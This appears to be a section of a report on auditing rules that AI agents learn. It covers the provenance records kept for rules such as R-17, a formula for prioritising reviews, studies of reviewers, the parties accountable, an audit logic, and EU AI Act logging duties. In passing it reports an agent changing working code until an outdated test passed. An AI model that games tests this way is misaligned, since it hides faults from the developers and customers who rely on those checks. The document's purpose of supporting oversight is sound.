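A complete record can show that a team followed its procedure even if the procedure was poor. For example, a team might accept the castling guard from *Phantom Guardrails* because it did not lower the score. Every entry in the team's record could be true, and a reviewer who compared the record with the procedure would find nothing wrong. *Phantom Guardrails* reports a total of 17 invented failures in 96 runs after adding three more models to its experiment.

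To judge whether a rule is good, someone has to compare what agents do with and without it. Dai and Wang's reviewers made this comparison for AgentGuard's rules as a set:

| Effect of the rules | Runs (of 300) |
|---|---|
| Prevented an abnormal action, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Prevented an abnormal action, with some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect that reviewers attributed to the rules | 139 |
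| Only harm, such as lost work or a new abnormal action | 32 |

R-17's record contains such a comparison only for its 40 test tasks. If developers' requests differ from those tasks, the rule might do more harm than the record suggests.

If a language model verified the rule, repeating the check may give a different answer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had models search a repository's documentation for outdated statements, including 47 he already knew about. Three runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same files each found between 22 and 25 of the 47, but not the same ones, so together they found 30. Runs of Claude Haiku 5.5 found between 7 and 18. All nine runs, across three models, missed the same 12 statements.

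A reviewer might find that a model that accepted a rule in March rejects it in June. This would not prove that anyone falsified the first result or that the rule got worse. The reviewer should repeat the check several times and add the new results with their dates, leaving the first result in place. Even if the runs agree, they could all have missed the same problem.

### Which rules to review first

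Some sets of learned rules are small enough for one person to read. The three sets that Xiao and colleagues tested in AIR ended with 6 to 11 guardrails each, and none grew in the final round. Over longer periods, though, instructions tend to accumulate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study by Chakrabarti of 1,867 repositories, in which instruction files grew by an average of 226 per cent over their lifetimes and developers were less likely to delete older instructions.

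An operator with hundreds of rules needs to decide which to review first. One option is to estimate how much each rule might cost if it is wrong:

priority = cost of one wrong decision × decisions per month × cautious estimate of the error rate

The first factor represents severity and the second represents reach. The third depends on the cases for and against the rule. The example below uses the 95th percentile described earlier, with invented costs and counts:

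| Rule | Cost of one wrong decision | Decisions per month | Cases for and against | Cautious error estimate | Possible monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-52: allow small payments to approved suppliers | $500 | 60 | 58 and 0 | 5% | $1,500 |
| R-40: no audit record | $40 | 10 | None known | 95% | $380 |
| R-9: ask before renaming a file | $1 | 500 | 10 and 0 | 24% | $120 |
| R-17, version 2 | $40 | 35 | 35 and 0 | 8% | $110 |

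R-52 comes first, despite having the most evidence, because its mistakes have serious consequences. R-40 comes second because nobody knows how often it is right. This order gives the operator a reason to keep good records, because a rule with a known history needs less urgent attention.

R-17 ranks last, despite a serious mistake, because version 2 inherited its parents' cases. If the merging program had rescored the new wording on the old cases, the cautious estimate would have risen to about 21 per cent and the possible cost to $300 a month. The rule would still have moved up only one place. An operator should therefore review every merged rule straight after the merger, regardless of its rank.

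Some contradictions also deserve a quick review even if each mistake does little harm. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, a block on dangerous commands stopped a harmless documentation edit because the edit quoted one of those commands. The same mistake happened again weeks later.

The formula leaves out age, so the operator should also review any rule that is past its retest date, regardless of its rank. Rules that prevent irreversible harm may need a separate list, because it is hard to value such harm realistically.

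### Do records help reviewers?

No published study appears to have tested whether an audit record for a learned rule makes reviewers faster or more accurate. The closest studies test how well people understand an agent's run or find a fault in it.

In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about ten traces from real coding sessions. They averaged 44.0 seconds per question with a visual display of the trace and 99.7 seconds with the coding tool's ordinary output. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that people understood failures 2.8 times faster with diagrams, explanations and recommendations than with raw traces. Technical users also proposed better fixes, scoring 4.3 out of 5 against 2.6 with raw traces, but the recommendations may have given them part of the answer.

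A smaller study, *AgentStepper* (2026), tested a tool that lets people step through an agent's run and see each change to the code. Three of the five people who used it found a bug in an agent program, compared with one person in the control group. People who already knew about language-model agents generally did better in both groups.

These studies suggest that a reviewer of R-17 would work faster if the record linked directly to the edited test. They do not show whether an activation time or a verifier identifier would help, because the researchers compared whole displays rather than individual fields.

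*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing one field of the record. Tang and others (2024), a different group from the one behind FGSE, observed 28 developers checking and repairing code. Developers who knew that a language model had written the code searched more, checked more and made better repairs, but also had a higher mental workload. A note that software had learned R-17 might affect a reviewer similarly, though she might stop noticing it if nearly every rule carried the same note.

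*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) also provides some evidence from AI reviewers, which were asked to find the false claims among 50 from each of three research agents. The reviewers were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's traces, which include checkpoints and links between results and their sources, than with those of the other two agents. They still missed some errors when the evidence was hard to find or interpret.

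Better studies are hard to do partly because researchers often don't know the right answer. *DiLLS* (2026), which studied how people diagnose failures in groups of agents, could not score the diagnoses against a correct answer, so it asked participants for supporting evidence. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that there are no benchmarks with known answers for the quality of provenance. The survey by Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its final output.

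Researchers could avoid this problem by planting faults in audit records, such as a lost exception or a copied test result. They could give some reviewers the full record and others a record with one field removed, then compare the two groups' speed and accuracy. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an average of 80 per cent of the planted errors but about 50 per cent of the real ones.

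## Who answers for a learned rule, and what do laws and standards require?

The reviewer now knows that a merging program dropped R-17's exception on 1 June and that nobody tested the result, but she doesn't know who has to answer for it. In one run, the agent changed working code until an outdated test passed. If that code had overcharged customers before anyone repaired it, the company would have to refund them and would want to know whose decision led to the mistake.

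Traceability means that someone can find out what happened, while accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain it and bear the consequences. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the *2026 Singapore Consensus* that the OECD's AI principles treat traceability as a foundation for accountability. R-17's record shows that a rule can be traceable without anyone being accountable for it, since the entry for version 2 lists the proposer as "merging program 1.4" and the approver as "none".

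The program's identifier helps in finding other merged rules that the same fault may have damaged. But someone has to explain what happened and pay any refund, so the record also needs to name a responsible person or organisation for each version. For an automatic merger, that could be whoever decided that mergers may take effect without approval. They may have done so months earlier by changing a setting, so the record should link to the entry for that change.

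### The parties

At least five parties could have something to explain about version 2:

| Party | What it controls | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and any changes to it | Did the model change after the test of 6 March? |
| Maker of the rule-learning system | How the software drafts, merges and tests rules | Why could a merger drop an exception and copy a test result? |
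| Deployer | Which agents use the rules, and which changes need approval | Why did mergers take effect without approval? |
| Approver | Whether a particular version takes effect | What did she check before accepting version 1? |
| External auditor | What the audit examines and reports | Did the audit cover merged rules? |

The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, which for R-17 is the engineer's company. If the company also wrote the merging program, it has to answer questions about that role too. The auditor answers for the quality of the audit, not for the rule, and would lose its independence if it helped choose the rules.

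An approver can fairly be held responsible only for what she saw. In Janus, which records agents' payments, an approver's signature covers her verdict but not the facts shown on her screen. Arslan acknowledges that someone could deceive her about those facts and still get a valid signature on the real proposal.

The agent's model can also mislead her by accident. Janus checks the amount that the agent declares, so if the model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, every check applies to 4,000. Arslan ran two tests on loan applications, using a program that approved everything. Janus paid four applications in one test and three in the other even though their text did not support the declared amount. A person in the program's place would have signed for a figure she had little reason to doubt. The deployer, which chose to let a model read the amounts, would be better able to explain the error.

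### Justifying an action at an audit

In *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, Cederquist, Corin and colleagues (2005) define what it means for a party to justify its actions. The parties are people and programs that share data under agreed policies. Nothing can stop them from breaching a policy, but an authority can later demand proof that they had permission.

In one of their examples, a policy allows people over 21 to drink alcohol if they pay $10 each time. When Alice has a beer, she logs the action together with a set of conditions *C* (she is over 21 and beer is alcoholic) and a set of obligations *O* (a particular $10 payment). Someone trustworthy must certify the conditions at the time, for example by checking her driving licence. At the audit, her proof *P* must establish that she had permission to drink the beer, and it must satisfy:

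cond(*P*) ⊆ *C* and oblig(*P*) ⊆ *O*

The proof can use only conditions and obligations that Alice logged with the action. If a permission applied only between 4.00 and 4.30 one afternoon and she logged nothing, she could not rely on it later. She may also log a promise, such as paying within a day, but she fails the audit if the day has passed and her log does not record the payment.

The logic distinguishes obligations that a party must meet once from those it must meet every time. Alice cannot use one payment to justify two beers. R-17 had a similar problem. Suppose the company's policy lets the rule system activate a version only after a new test run. The system used the run of 6 March to justify activating version 1, so it could not reuse that run for version 2, and the merger would fail the audit.

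Responsibility can also move from one party to another. Suppose the head of engineering had told the rule system that merged rules may inherit their parents' test results. The system could then justify the merger by citing her permission, and she would have to show that she was entitled to give it. If the chief technology officer had given her that authority, the auditor would question him next. Cederquist and colleagues describe a procedure that follows these links from party to party and prove that it always finishes.

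In their logic, whoever creates a piece of data owns it, and the chain can end with that owner, who may set any policy for the data. Applied literally to R-17, this would make the drafting model the owner, because it wrote the rule. A company that uses learned rules therefore has to appoint an owner for them.

An unlogged action counts as having no conditions or obligations, so it fails the audit if its justification depends on either. This is harsher than treating an empty field as unknown, but the two approaches can work together. If R-17's test result were missing, the team responsible for keeping it could not cite the test in its defence, even though the test may have been run. That would be unfair if someone else had deleted the log, which is another reason to keep a copy with a second party.

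Passing such an audit shows that a party had permission, not that it made a good decision. The logic also does not cover withdrawn permissions. Cederquist and colleagues considered covering them impractical when the parties are widely scattered, though a single company could check a central list.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives examples such as systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would qualify, but a coding agent that fixes rounding errors probably would not.

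Consider a hypothetical bank whose lending agent approves a loan based on a forged payslip. The rule system responds with rule L-4: "refer an application to a person if nobody has verified the payslip". Three articles would govern the agent's logs:

- **Article 12:** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*.
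- **Article 19:** The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must keep the automatic logs under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, as shown in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
- **Article 26:** The deployer must do the same for the logs under its own control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

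In both cases, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the bank's agent, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay is meant to allow time for the necessary standards and support.

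Six months may be too short to keep the logs behind a learned rule. If the same minimum applied to R-17, the company could delete the trace of 2 March on 2 September, a week before the rule's planned retest. Since the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, one could argue that logs supporting a rule should be kept for as long as the rule is active. The bank would have to reconcile this interpretation with any duty to delete its customers' data.

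### Would the required logs show where a rule came from?

The logs required by Article 12 of the EU AI Act would probably show only part of a learned rule's origin. No official guidance appears to address learned rules, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. The answers here are therefore an interpretation of Article 12.

The article requires logs of events relevant to three purposes. They must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. For L-4, this suggests the following:

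| Part of L-4's history | Would Article 12 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The loan based on a forged payslip | Very likely | It happened during use and revealed a possible risk |
| L-4's activation | Probably | It changed how the system treats applicants |
| The link between L-4 and that loan | Unclear | It explains a change but is not an event during use |
| The test L-4 passed, and who ran it | Unclear | The article does not mention tests of later changes |
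| L-4's tested scope | Probably not | It describes the evidence for the rule, not an event |

The case for logging the activation depends on what "substantial modification" means. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A provider could argue that it planned for the system to learn rules, so no single rule counts as a substantial modification. But someone would need to see which rules had taken effect to judge whether they stayed within that plan.

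Article 12 requires logs to identify human verifiers only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These verifiers check individual matches, so even these logs would not identify whoever verified a learned rule.

Other parts of the Act may give providers a reason to keep more. Bengio and colleagues point to Article 15, which requires measures to reduce the risk that the outputs of a system that continues to learn after release distort its later behaviour through feedback loops. A provider might need a record of the links between rules to show that a mistaken rule had not produced others, as R-17 may have produced R-31.

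Different companies could also hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose the bank stores the lending agent's traces while a separate supplier drafts and tests the rules on its own servers. Articles 19 and 26 apply to providers and deployers, and cover only the logs that each controls. The bank would probably need a contract that requires the supplier to keep L-4's test results and hand them over for an audit.

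### Duties under the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus covers agents more directly than the Act but has no legal force. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on it, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the report's auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards.

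The companion report divides the work as follows:

- **Agent developers** build the logging system. It should capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Users should also be able to inspect what the agent did for them.
- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs against tampering and use them to detect and respond to incidents.
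- **Whoever coordinates several agents** keeps the logs consistent across those agents and the organisations involved.

If R-17 blocked an edit, such a log might show that the rule had influenced the agent, but not necessarily why the rule existed. Other parts of the companion report come closer to covering that reason. They say that developers should validate new information before an agent stores it in long-term memory, and should make it possible to restore an earlier state. They also say that model developers should signal material changes to a model, so R-17's team would know when to test the rule again.

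Bengio and colleagues also cite the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that recommends verifiable provenance for the data that defines an agent's behaviour. A learned rule fits that description well, but the recommendation does not specify which facts about the rule a company should keep, or for how long.

### Standards still in draft

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, could eventually supply some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry and the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, also list it as a final draft, so it does not yet appear to have been published.

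VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft, which may differ from the final text. The draft calls for log entries during ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries should include the time, the component involved, details of any error and the system's response to it, and user identifiers where privacy permits. The draft provides a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format.

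An operator could use this structure to log a block by R-17 and add its own field for the rule's evidence, but nothing in VDE's summary suggests that the draft requires one. The draft would also limit long-term storage to logs that an organisation needs for legal or regulatory reasons. A company that followed this advice might delete the trace behind R-17 while the rule is still active, because no law requires the company to keep the trace.

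Following ISO/IEC 24970 would not by itself give a company a presumption of compliance with the Act. Smith explains that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to do that, and it was also unfinished in June.

Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, proposes linking records of what an agent did, whether it had permission, and where it got the belief that led it to act. An auditor with only a record of the action could confirm that an agent made a payment without learning that the reason came from an untrusted tool result. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard. Anyone may replace or abandon it, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

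### The costs of naming people

A more detailed record could make accountability worse by spreading blame among too many people. Version 2's record might list the developer of the merging program, the administrator who installed it, the head of engineering who allowed automatic merging and the engineer who approved version 1. Each could reasonably say that someone else should have noticed the missing exception.

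One solution is to name a single owner for each active version of a rule. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It looks for a named reviewer, what that person may decide, when they must intervene and how to raise a problem.

A single owner could become a scapegoat if she has the title but no power to act. The company should ask whether R-17's owner could have suspended version 2 on 20 June without anyone's permission. If not, the person who could have suspended it is a better choice of owner.

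Keeping records can also turn into paperwork that replaces judgement. R-17's record has 14 fields. At two minutes per field, a person would need about 93 hours to fill in the same record for 200 rules, and could do it without reading a single trace. Reviewers would be more likely to approve rules out of habit, and the completed forms would make this harder to notice. Software can fill in versions, times and hashes, which leaves people more time for questions such as whether an exception is missing.

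The third concern is the effect on people named in the logs. R-17's decision log could show how often each developer asked the agent to change a failing test. A manager might treat a high number as a sign of careless work, although many of the requests were legitimate. Developers who feared this might stop reporting wrong blocks, and the rule system would lose the contradictions needed to detect a bad rule.

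Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That notice would not by itself prevent a manager from misusing the logs. Pseudonyms would help, but a plain hash of a name is a poor pseudonym. In a company of 200 people, anyone with the staff list could hash every name and look for a match. Rampalli raises this problem for hashes of easily guessed data and recommends adding a random value before hashing.

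Approvers' names need less protection than those of developers who appear in the record only because they used the agent. An approver makes a decision that affects other people's work, and the company can tell her beforehand that an auditor may learn her name. The widely shared version of the record could give only her role, with her name kept in a restricted file that the auditor can open.
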